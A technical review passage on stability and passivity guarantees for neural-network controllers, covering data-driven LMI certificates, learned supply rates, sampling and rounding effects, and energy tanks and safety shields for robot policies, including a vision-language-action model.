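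$$V(x^{+})-V(x)=g^\top\bigl(X^{+\top}PX^{+}-X^\top PX\bigr)g .$$

The expression no longer contains A or B, and substituting it into the model-based LMI leaves the LMI's size and unknowns unchanged. With noise, X⁺ is uncertain, and one more multiplier covers every noise matrix within the bound. This adds only 2n rows to the LMI, so the amount of computation still depends mainly on the number of neurons.

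The example applies Yin and colleagues' pendulum controller to a linearised model sampled every 0.02 s. With two states and one input, three recorded steps are enough. The certified ellipse of starting states has an area of 1.76 without noise and 1.42 with noise.

The noise in this test is very small. Its root sum of squares over all three steps is at most about 0.0007 rad for the angle and about 0.0007 rad/s for the speed. For a 0.5 m rod, replacing sin θ with θ causes an error this large in a single step at about 13 degrees. A recording from a real pendulum would have to stay within this angle, and even then the proof would cover only the linearised plant.

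The theorem for noisy data also requires exactly n + m steps, so the engineer can't reduce the effect of noise by recording for longer. Zhang, Coulson and Xu acknowledge that data from normal closed-loop operation may fail the rank condition, and leave the problem to future work. The data come close to failing it if the network acts almost linearly near the upright position, because u is then nearly Kx at every step and the stacked data matrix is close to rank n. Adding a test signal to the torque during the recording would avoid the problem, because the derivation needs only the torque that the plant received.

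The certificate proves convergence only when there are no disturbances, and it does not bound the gain from disturbance to output. The same substitution would work in the dissipation inequality if the data were noise-free and the engineer knew where the disturbance enters the plant, but the paper does not take this step.

The set of equations consistent with the data is harder to handle for nonlinear plants. According to *Control-Oriented System Identification*, linear and polynomial plants lead to convex problems, but general nonlinear plants lead to non-convex ones even when the equations are known. Hu, Liu and Wang (*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, 2026) therefore identify a model first, then train a controller and a neural Lyapunov function under conditions that allow for perturbations in the data. They check these conditions with an SMT solver and use a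 separate local analysis near the equilibrium.

### Controllers derived from a learned supply rate

So far the supply rate has been a fixed formula that the engineer chooses. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, learn it together with the storage function. Their supply rate depends on the state and the control signal u:

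$$s=\begin{bmatrix}x\\u\end{bmatrix}^\top\begin{bmatrix}Q(x)&S(x)\\S(x)^\top&R(x)\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}x\\u\end{bmatrix},\qquad R(x)\succ0 .$$

Networks represent Q, S, R and V. Completing the square gives

$$s=v^\top Rv-x^\top\Delta x,\qquad v=u+R^{-1}S^\top x,\qquad \Delta=SR^{-1}S^\top-Q .$$

The controller u = −R⁻¹Sᵀx makes v zero, which gives the smallest possible supply. If the plant satisfies the dissipation inequality and Δ is positive definite, then dV/dt ≤ −xᵀΔx, so V is a Lyapunov function for the closed loop.

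For the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u, let p = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 and choose

$$V=px^2,\qquad s=2px^2+2pxu+u^2 .$$

Then s − dV/dt = u², which is never negative, and Δ = p² − 2p = 1. The controller is u = −2.41x. Every plant dx/dt = ax + u with a ≤ 1 satisfies the same inequality, so the certificate covers them all.

The controller also minimises a cost, the integral of (s − dV/dt) + xᵀΔx. Along any trajectory that converges to zero, this integral equals V(x₀) plus the integral of vᵀRv, so v = 0 is the best choice. In the example the cost is x² + u², but in general it depends on the learned functions. Training only pushes it towards the cost the user wants, so the optimality guarantee applies to the cost that training produces.

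Their inequality also implies a disturbance bound that they do not state. If a disturbance d adds to the control signal, v equals d, and

$$\frac{dV}{dt}\;\le\;d^\top R(x)d-x^\top\Delta(x)x .$$

Where R is at most r and Δ is at least δ, the gain from d to x is at most √(r/δ). In the example, the bound is 1 and the true gain is 0.71. The bound holds as long as the state stays in the region where the inequality holds.

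Training uses the plant's equations, which must have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The dissipation inequality is quadratic in u, so it holds for all u exactly when a matrix that depends only on x is positive semidefinite, and training needs to sample only states. Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for counterexamples during training, and the solver dReal then checks the conditions on a whole box of states.

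The comparison below gives the mean cost over 30 random starts, as the sum of x² + u² along simulated trajectories:

| Plant | Trained with a Lyapunov function | Learned supply rate | Learned supply rate, cost term in training | Trained on trajectories alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | – | 34.4 | 19.5 | 15.0 |
| Pendulum | 119.7 | 75.2 | 37.8 | 38.8 |
| Pendulum, controller with memory | 125.7 | 42.5 | 15.1 | 13.7 |
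| Flexible rod on a cart | 3,191 | 413 | 361 | 284 |

On the linear circuit, the best stabilising controller also scores 19.5, where lower is better. The controller trained on trajectories alone scores lower only because it doesn't stabilise the circuit and the finite test leaves out what happens later. On the rod, where the verified box extends only 0.1 from the equilibrium in each coordinate, the score with the learned supply rate is 27% higher than with training without a guarantee.

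As in Junnarkar and colleagues' pendulum certificate, the strict inequality in the check cannot hold at the origin, and the paper gives no separate argument for small states. The printed test for R ≻ 0 is xᵀR(x)x > 0, which multiplies a matrix sized for the inputs by the state vector. Even when the sizes match, it tests R(x) only in the direction of x. For plants with one input, R is a single number, so it is enough to check that R is positive.

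### The same idea on a power grid, without equations

Solar and wind plants feed the grid through electronic converters. A virtual synchronous generator is a converter whose software imitates the inertia and damping of a rotating generator. After a short circuit, the converters must return to a common frequency. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Power System Stability Enhancement with Dissipativity-Based Neural Control*, apply the learned supply rate to this problem in discrete time and use no equations. A recorded triple (x_k, u_k, x_{k+1}) is enough to evaluate

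$$V(x_{k+1})-V(x_k)\le s(x_k,u_k),$$

so training can penalise violations directly. The form of the networks makes V and R positive definite for all weights. The dissipation inequality and the condition Δ ≻ 0 are only training penalties.

The smaller test system has one converter connected to a grid of fixed frequency. A short circuit lasts 0.23 s, after which a line stays disconnected. The converter recovers with the neural controller but loses synchronism without it. The larger system is a modified version of Kundur's two-area benchmark with four converters. After a 0.32 s fault, two converters fail to synchronise with the other two unless the neural controller acts.

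In both cases, Wang and colleagues trained on the system after the fault, with the line already disconnected, and assume the operator knows its new equilibrium. A different line failure would need new data or at least a new test. They also write that one has to run the controller to find out whether it stabilises the system.

No program checks that the learned inequality holds between the recorded points. For the four converters, the training data come from 2,500 simulations of 2,000 steps each, or 5 million triples before filtering. The state has seven variables (four frequencies and three relative angles), which with the four inputs makes 11 dimensions. A grid of 5 million points in 11 dimensions would have only about four points along each axis. The simulation also contains filters and inner control loops whose states the networks do not see, so the same measured pair (x, u) can lead to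 different next states.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the inequality holds on the whole region, so the guarantee for the grid is conditional on that assumption. The evidence for the trained controllers comes from two simulated faults, one on each system.

### Controllers that are passive by design

For a plant that is passive by its physics, nobody has to learn the inequality. A single converter connected to a grid of fixed frequency shows how. Let ν be its relative frequency deviation and δ its voltage angle:

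$$M\dot\nu=P_{\rm ref}-P(\delta)-D\nu+u,\qquad \dot\delta=\omega_{\rm B}\nu .$$

M is the inertia, D the damping, P(δ) the electrical power delivered, P_ref its set point and ω_B = 377 rad/s the nominal frequency of 60 Hz. With δ\* as the equilibrium angle, take

$$V=\tfrac12M\nu^2+\frac1{\omega_{\rm B}}\int_{\delta^*}^{\delta}\bigl(P(z)-P_{\rm ref}\bigr)dz,\qquad \frac{dV}{dt}=u\nu-D\nu^2 .$$

This holds for every M, D and curve P(δ), so an engineer can show that the converter is passive from u to ν near its equilibrium without knowing any of them exactly. If a network outputs a number c(x) ≥ 0 and the controller sets u = −c(x)ν, the frequency deviation decays to zero for all network weights and all positive M and D.

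The region of starting states does depend on the parameters. Suppose P(δ) = sin δ and P_ref = 0.5 in the grid's units, so the equilibrium angle is 30 degrees. The converter loses synchronism beyond 150 degrees, and V at that angle with zero frequency deviation is 0.685/377 ≈ 0.0018. With M = 4 s, the value in both grid tests, the set of states with V below this level includes frequency deviations of up to 3.0%, or 1.8 Hz, at the equilibrium angle. If M could be as large as 8 s, the guaranteed limit falls to 1.3 Hz. The engineer therefore needs to know the power curve and an upper bound on M to state the region, but not to prove stability.

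The feedback theorem gives a finite gain only if one of the two systems is passive enough to make up for any shortage of passivity in the other. A power disturbance d adds νd to dV/dt, so the gain from d to ν is at most 1/(D + c_min), where c_min is the smallest value that c(x) can take. With D = 5, the gain is at most 0.2 if c_min = 0 and at most 0.05 if c_min = 15. A network with a positive c_min guarantees a finite gain even if D is unknown or zero. These bounds apply only while the state stays in the region where the certificate holds.

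The same argument applies to the pendulum with the spring-and-damper controller. With a stiffness of 1 Nm/rad, the proof requires only that mgℓ < 1 Nm. For a 0.5 m rod, it covers every mass up to 0.20 kg and any amount of friction, provided the motor can deliver the commanded torque.

A network can also act on the accumulated error, as in a proportional-integral controller, to cancel a constant disturbance. The integral part can hold a constant output at zero input, so it has no output strictness of its own. Wang, Miao and colleagues report that an earlier neural controller of this type requires a strictly passive plant with a known storage function and supply rate.

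This form of passivity fails when lines with electrical resistance join several converters. The power that converter i delivers then contains a term G cos(δᵢ − δⱼ), where the conductance G represents line losses. Because this term has the same sign for both converters, no single function of the angles has all the delivered powers as its slopes, so the integral in V has no counterpart. Wang and colleagues cite such restrictive assumptions as a reason to learn a more general supply rate.

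### Choosing between them

| Approach | Plant | Needed in advance | Recorded data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Coulson and Xu | Linear | Number of states, noise bound | n + m steps with the full state | Convergence from an ellipse, for every plant that fits |
| Wang, Miao and colleagues | Nonlinear, linear in the input | Equations | None | Convergence near the equilibrium for the given equations, subject to the check near zero |
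| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Nonlinear | Equilibrium after the fault | Up to 5 million steps | Recovery in two simulated faults, no proof |
| Passive by design | Passive | Form of the storage function, parameter bounds for the region | None | Convergence and a gain for all allowed parameters |

The approaches also differ in how a false assumption shows up. If no linear plant fits the recording within the noise bound, the bound is too small or the plant is not linear. Even if some linear plants fit, the true plant may not be among them, and the LMI would then certify only other plants. A recording can also disprove passivity, since a passive plant cannot deliver net energy over a cycle that returns it to its starting state. But for a nonlinear plant, no finite number of recorded cycles proves passivity without further assumptions, so passivity has to be proved from the physics.

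## Keeping the guarantee in sampled and running controllers

A certificate applies to equations, but the device that runs the controller reads its sensors at intervals, rounds every number and responds with a delay. Any of these differences can make the dissipation inequality fail, even if the proof is correct.

### Loss of passivity by sampling

The integrator dx/dt = u with output y = x is passive, with storage V = ½x². Suppose a digital controller holds u constant for a time h. The next state is x⁺ = x + hu, so

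$$V(x^{+})-V(x)=hux+\tfrac12h^2u^2 .$$

The supply computed from the samples is h·u·y = hux, so the storage rises by ½h²u² more than the supply. For h = 0.01 and u = 2, the excess is 0.0002 per step. It arises because the output changes during the step, but the supply is computed from a sample taken at the start. Euler's method is exact for an integrator with constant input, so numerical error is not the cause.

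No other storage function fixes this. Starting from x = 0, applying u = 2 for one step and u = −2 for the next returns the state to zero, while the sampled supply is 0 in the first step and −0.0004 in the second. Each repetition of the cycle extracts another 0.0004 without limit, so the available storage is infinite. *On feedback passivation under sampling* (2021) attributes the loss to the lack of a direct link between input and output, meaning that the sampled output does not respond to the input of the same step.

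This loss of passivity can destabilise the closed loop. In continuous time, the feedback u = −ky stabilises the integrator for every k > 0, but the sampled loop x⁺ = (1 − hk)x diverges for k > 200. The passivity indices give the same limit. The excess ½h²u² gives the sampled integrator an input index of −h/2, which the controller's output index of 1/k offsets only if k < 2/h = 200.

Xu, Ozay and Gupta (2018), in *Passivity-Based Analysis of Sampled and Quantized Control Implementations*, bound the loss for nonlinear systems too. Let γ be the gain from the input to the rate of change of the output (leaving out any part of the output that depends directly on the input). Sampling then reduces the indices δ and ε to no less than

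$$\delta'=\delta-h\gamma-h^2\gamma^2(1+\lambda)|\varepsilon|,\qquad \varepsilon'=\varepsilon-\frac{|\varepsilon|}{\lambda},$$

for any λ > 0, apart from an allowance for the starting state. For the integrator, γ = 1 and the formula gives δ′ = −h. This is twice the true shortage, so it allows gains only up to 100. In the paper's example with two states, a period of 0.3 s reduces the indices from 0.30 and 0.56 to 0.22 and 0.51. With the same λ = 10, δ′ stays non-negative for periods up to about 0.77 s. An LMI for the sampled model itself gives 0.20 and 0.98, so neither method is better for both indices.

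### Proofs for the sampled loop

*Towards Passivity-informed Data-driven Predictive Control* (Pan, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a sampling scheme that preserves passivity exactly for linear systems. The scheme holds the input constant over each step of length h and replaces the sampled output with its average ȳ over that step. The energy supplied during the step is then exactly h·uᵀȳ. For the integrator, ȳ = x + hu/2, which adds the ½h²u² that was missing from the supply when it was computed from the sampled output. If the output is a velocity, its average is the change in position divided by h.

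Averaging makes the energy account correct, but the gain is still limited, because the average is known only at the end of the step and the controller must use the previous one. With u_k = −kȳ_{k−1}, the integrator loop is again stable only for k < 200.

*On feedback passivation under sampling* describes a modified output for nonlinear systems that keeps the sampled system passive. *Krasovskii Passivity for Sampled-data Stabilization and Output Consensus* (2023) defines a form of passivity directly for sampled nonlinear systems and uses it to design controllers, including some for plants with unknown constant disturbances.

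One can also state the whole proof in discrete time, as Luong and Moon do for their learned models. The sampled equations are exact for a linear plant with a held input, so an LMI for them covers every sampling instant, but they are usually approximate for a nonlinear plant. Junnarkar and colleagues certify their pendulum for an Euler model with a step of 0.01 s. The motor's full torque accelerates the rod at 20 rad/s², which moves it by 0.001 rad within one step, and Euler's formula omits this movement. The certified disturbance acts only on the torque, so it does not cover this error in the angle. The verifier could treat the error as another disturbance with a known bound, but this would add a dimension to the problem.

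*Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* proves its guarantee in continuous time, but its simulations hold the measurement and the control signal constant for 0.01 s at a time on the pendulum and 0.001 s on the cart. Such short steps probably do little harm, though the paper does not prove this.

### Rounding in the verifier and in the device

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits. In single precision, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. If V is close to 1 and the verifier finds a margin of 10⁻⁷ in the dissipation inequality, two rounding errors can make a negative margin appear positive.

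*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used such errors to attack image classifiers. An attacker could also get wrong results from CROWN, the forerunner of α,β-CROWN, by altering a network's weights or architecture. Interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards, as in Cyranka and colleagues' proofs, removes the verifier's own error.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that such a verifier bounds the network's exact output, whereas the deployed device computes a rounded one, so the bound may not hold in deployment. The rounded output depends on the order of operations. In single precision, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ is 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 is 1. Szász and colleagues built networks containing a neuron that detects differences in the order or precision of operations and changes the network's behaviour. Every verifier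 they tested was vulnerable. According to *TAO* (2025), the order may vary between runs on the same system, and software that keeps it constant is slower.

These networks were built to deceive, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. The attacks matter most to someone who receives a controller from an untrusted supplier. In a controller that wasn't built to deceive, rounding acts like a small disturbance. If it changes the torque by at most 10⁻⁵ Nm, a pendulum certificate for disturbances of up to 0.075 Nm still covers outside disturbances of up to 0.07499 Nm. This argument requires a proven bound on the rounding error, and it doesn't cover errors in the controller's internal state, because the certified disturbance acts only on the torque.

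Very small devices may quantise signals, rounding them to coarse multiples of some step μ. Xu and colleagues show that this adds a constant proportional to μ² to the supply rate. In their example, for one choice of the free constants in their theorem, a resolution of 0.01 for input and output adds 0.0036 per step and leaves both indices positive. With this constant, the proof no longer gives convergence to zero. If large states always show up in the inputs and outputs within a few steps, the state of the loop still ends up in a bounded set, which shrinks as the resolution improves.

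### Delay, actuator limits and larger disturbances

If the controller of the sampled integrator acts on a measurement that is one step old, the largest stable gain falls from 200 to 100. With a delay of ten steps, it is about 15. A discrete-time proof can include a known delay by adding to the state the commands that have not yet taken effect, which adds one dimension per input for each step of delay. Ten extra dimensions would be far too many for branch and bound, since the largest systems verified so far have eight.

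Of the certificates in the earlier sections, only the disk margin makes any allowance for delay. For the cart with the elastic rod, it covers phase shifts up to 20 degrees. Every delay, however short, exceeds that limit at high enough frequencies and so lies outside the certified set. A 10 ms delay, for example, exceeds it above 35 rad/s. For a linear loop, an engineer could check from the frequency response whether those high frequencies matter. A loop with a neural network has no such response, so a proof would need a filtered IQC that describes the delay itself.

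Yin et al. and Junnarkar et al. include the torque limit in their pendulum certificates. The certificate in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers* omits it, although the simulations in the 2024 preprint clip the torque at ±2 Nm, so the proof covers only trajectories on which the commanded torque stays within that limit.

A disturbance larger than the certificate assumes can drive the state out of the certified interval, and the state may not return. The one-neuron loop used earlier, x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8 tanh(x) + d, is certified for |x| ≤ 1.9 and |d| ≤ 0.38. Starting from x = 0, a constant disturbance of d = 0.5 drives the state out of this interval at step 16. If the disturbance stops then, the state returns to zero, although the certificate no longer guarantees it. If the disturbance lasts until step 25, the state passes 4.0 and grows without bound even after the disturbance ends.

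The certificate still gives some warning time when a disturbance exceeds the assumed limit. Its inequality V(x⁺) ≤ 0.8V(x) + 25d² holds for disturbances of every size as long as |x| ≤ 1.9. With d = 0.5, it guarantees that the state stays in that range for three steps, whereas the real loop stays there for 15. A branch-and-bound certificate gives no such estimate, because the verifier has checked only disturbances up to the assumed limit. With either certificate, a device that measures the whole state can compute V at every step and switch to a backup controller before V reaches its value at the edge of the certified set.

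### Passivity observers and energy tanks

If nobody can prove passivity in advance, the device can enforce it while the controller runs. This is attractive for robots that touch unknown objects, because a passive robot stays stable in contact with any passive object. The method must track the energy that the motors deliver. If a motor holds a constant torque w while its joint turns from q_k to q_{k+1}, it delivers energy w(q_{k+1} − q_k). *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (Zanella, Palli and colleagues, 2023) notes that this formula is exact for any sampling period if the position sensor is at the motor.

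A passivity observer adds up the energy the controller has absorbed, and a negative sum means the controller has generated energy. In 2002, Hannaford and Ryu combined the observer with a rule that adds damping to remove this deficit. Suppose the motor first brakes a joint with 1 Nm over 0.02 rad, which brings the sum to 0.02 J. It then drives the joint with 2 Nm over another 0.02 rad, so the sum falls to −0.02 J. If the joint turns at 2 rad/s, it covers a further 0.02 rad in the next 0.01 s, and an extra braking torque of 1 Nm over that angle removes the deficit.

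An energy tank starts with a positive budget e₀ instead. In Zanella and colleagues' version, each step works as follows:

1. If the tank holds more than a small reserve, the motor applies the torque that the policy requests. Otherwise the torque is zero.
2. At the end of the step, the program computes w(q_{k+1} − q_k) and subtracts it from the tank if it is positive.

The following run has a budget of 0.12 J and a reserve of 0.05 J:

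| Step | Requested torque (Nm) | Rotation (rad) | Energy delivered (J) | Tank afterwards (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 2 (blocked) | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |

Braking in step 3 does not refill the tank, because many motors cannot recover the energy. The program can measure how much energy a step used only after the step ends, so the reserve must be at least the most energy one step can use. The motor then never injects more than the initial budget, whatever the policy outputs.

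Zanella and colleagues prove that the robot's energy plus the tank's content never rises by more than the energy supplied from outside. How much protection this gives depends on the size of the tank. A budget of 100 J satisfies the theorem, but it could accelerate a 4 kg arm to 7 m/s. They suggest measuring the energy that the policy uses in normal runs and filling the tank with slightly more than the largest value. An empty tank then also indicates that something unusual has happened.

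The tank limits the energy that the controller injects but does not ensure that the controller completes its task. If the tank empties while the pendulum is near upright, the torque drops to zero and the rod falls. Gravity supplies up to 1.47 J during the fall without changing the tank's energy level, and the rod passes the lowest point at up to 8.9 rad/s.

### Learned robot policies with an energy budget

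Zanella and colleagues added an energy tank to an existing policy that opens a door with a simulated seven-joint arm. They set the tank's energy budget using 100 undisturbed episodes. When an external force disturbed the arm, the policy's energy use stopped rising at the budget with the tank, but kept rising without it.

They also trained pendulum policies with the tank in place, ending an episode when the tank was empty. The reward must therefore never be negative, or a policy could improve its return by emptying the tank early. Training converged more slowly than without the tank but reached about the same return, and the final policy used less energy. During training, the policy without the tank sometimes used almost 50 times as much energy as the one with it.

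A tank alone allows the policy to spend the whole budget in one burst. Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, therefore limit the power as well. Their robot finds its way through a maze by touch, and the policy chooses the arm's next target position and how stiffly the arm holds it. In 300 test episodes per setting, with violations ending an episode, the results were:

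| Limits in training and testing | Success |
|---|---|
| Contact force only | 100% |
| Force and 8 J budget | 99.3% |
| Force and 4 J budget | 91.3% |
| Force, 8 J budget and 0.7 W power limit | 62% |

The 62% is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 40 points, so the policies differed widely. Only 7 of the 114 failures in that setting were violations. In the other 107, the robot did not finish, which fits the paper's observation that a power limit makes the policy too conservative to explore.

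For deployment, Zhang and colleagues add a filter that scales down the torque when the power is too high and stops changes in stiffness when the tank is empty. The policy trained with only the force limit kept breaking the power limit without the filter, but no policy broke an energy limit in simulation when the filter was on. However, the rule for an empty tank, as printed, still lets the policy move the target position. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, moving the target 3 cm puts up to 0.45 J into the virtual spring between arm and target, so freezing the stiffness does not by itself keep the controller passive.

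On a real robot arm, the policies trained with energy limits succeeded in all nine trials, three for each setting. The policy trained without them failed in one of its three trials because it pushed too hard at a turn. According to the text, the filter kept this policy passive, but according to a caption, its behaviour was non-passive. If the text is right, a passive controller exerted too much force in the failed trial.

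*PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) applies the idea to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The network outputs a proposed mass, damping and stiffness for a virtual mass on a spring, rather than motor commands. These values determine how the arm yields on contact. A separate program, the shield, checks them 250 times a second. It subtracts energy from the tank for every increase in mass or stiffness and adds the energy lost to damping.

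Suppose the network proposes raising the stiffness from 500 to 1,500 N/m and the spring may be stretched by up to 5 cm. The increase could add ½ · 1,000 · 0.05² = 1.25 J of stored energy, and a safety factor of 1.2 raises the amount to be drawn from the tank to 1.5 J. If the tank holds 1 J and must keep 0.5 J, only 0.5 J is available, so the shield allows a third of the change and the stiffness rises to 833 N/m. If a proposal is more than 0.3 s old, the shield discards it and makes the arm softer and more damped, which keeps late network outputs out of the contact loop.

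The shield's theorem holds for any source of proposals, but it allows a numerical error at every step, like the ½h²u² of the sampled integrator. The paper does not bound this error. At 250 steps per second, an error of 10⁻⁴ J per step would add 1.5 J in a minute. The theorem also covers only the virtual mass and spring, not how accurately the real arm follows them.

In 1,000 tests with adversarial proposals, the shield's output always met the condition that limits increases in mass, while about half of the unfiltered proposals violated it. When a real robot had to plug in a connector, Cao and colleagues' system succeeded in 27 of 30 trials, compared with 18 for a controller with an energy tank and 11 for the shield without the network's scene understanding. Adding a safety filter to π0.5, another vision-language-action model, raised the share of simulated trials within the safety limits from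 87.5% to 95.8% and left the success rate unchanged at 26.4%, so enforcing the limits does not have to reduce performance.

In 192 simulated connector trials, the system never violated the passivity condition, but it exceeded the force or torque limits in about nine trials. In another simulated test, random proposals went through the same shield, and the robot completed none of 144 tasks and failed the safety criterion in 30.
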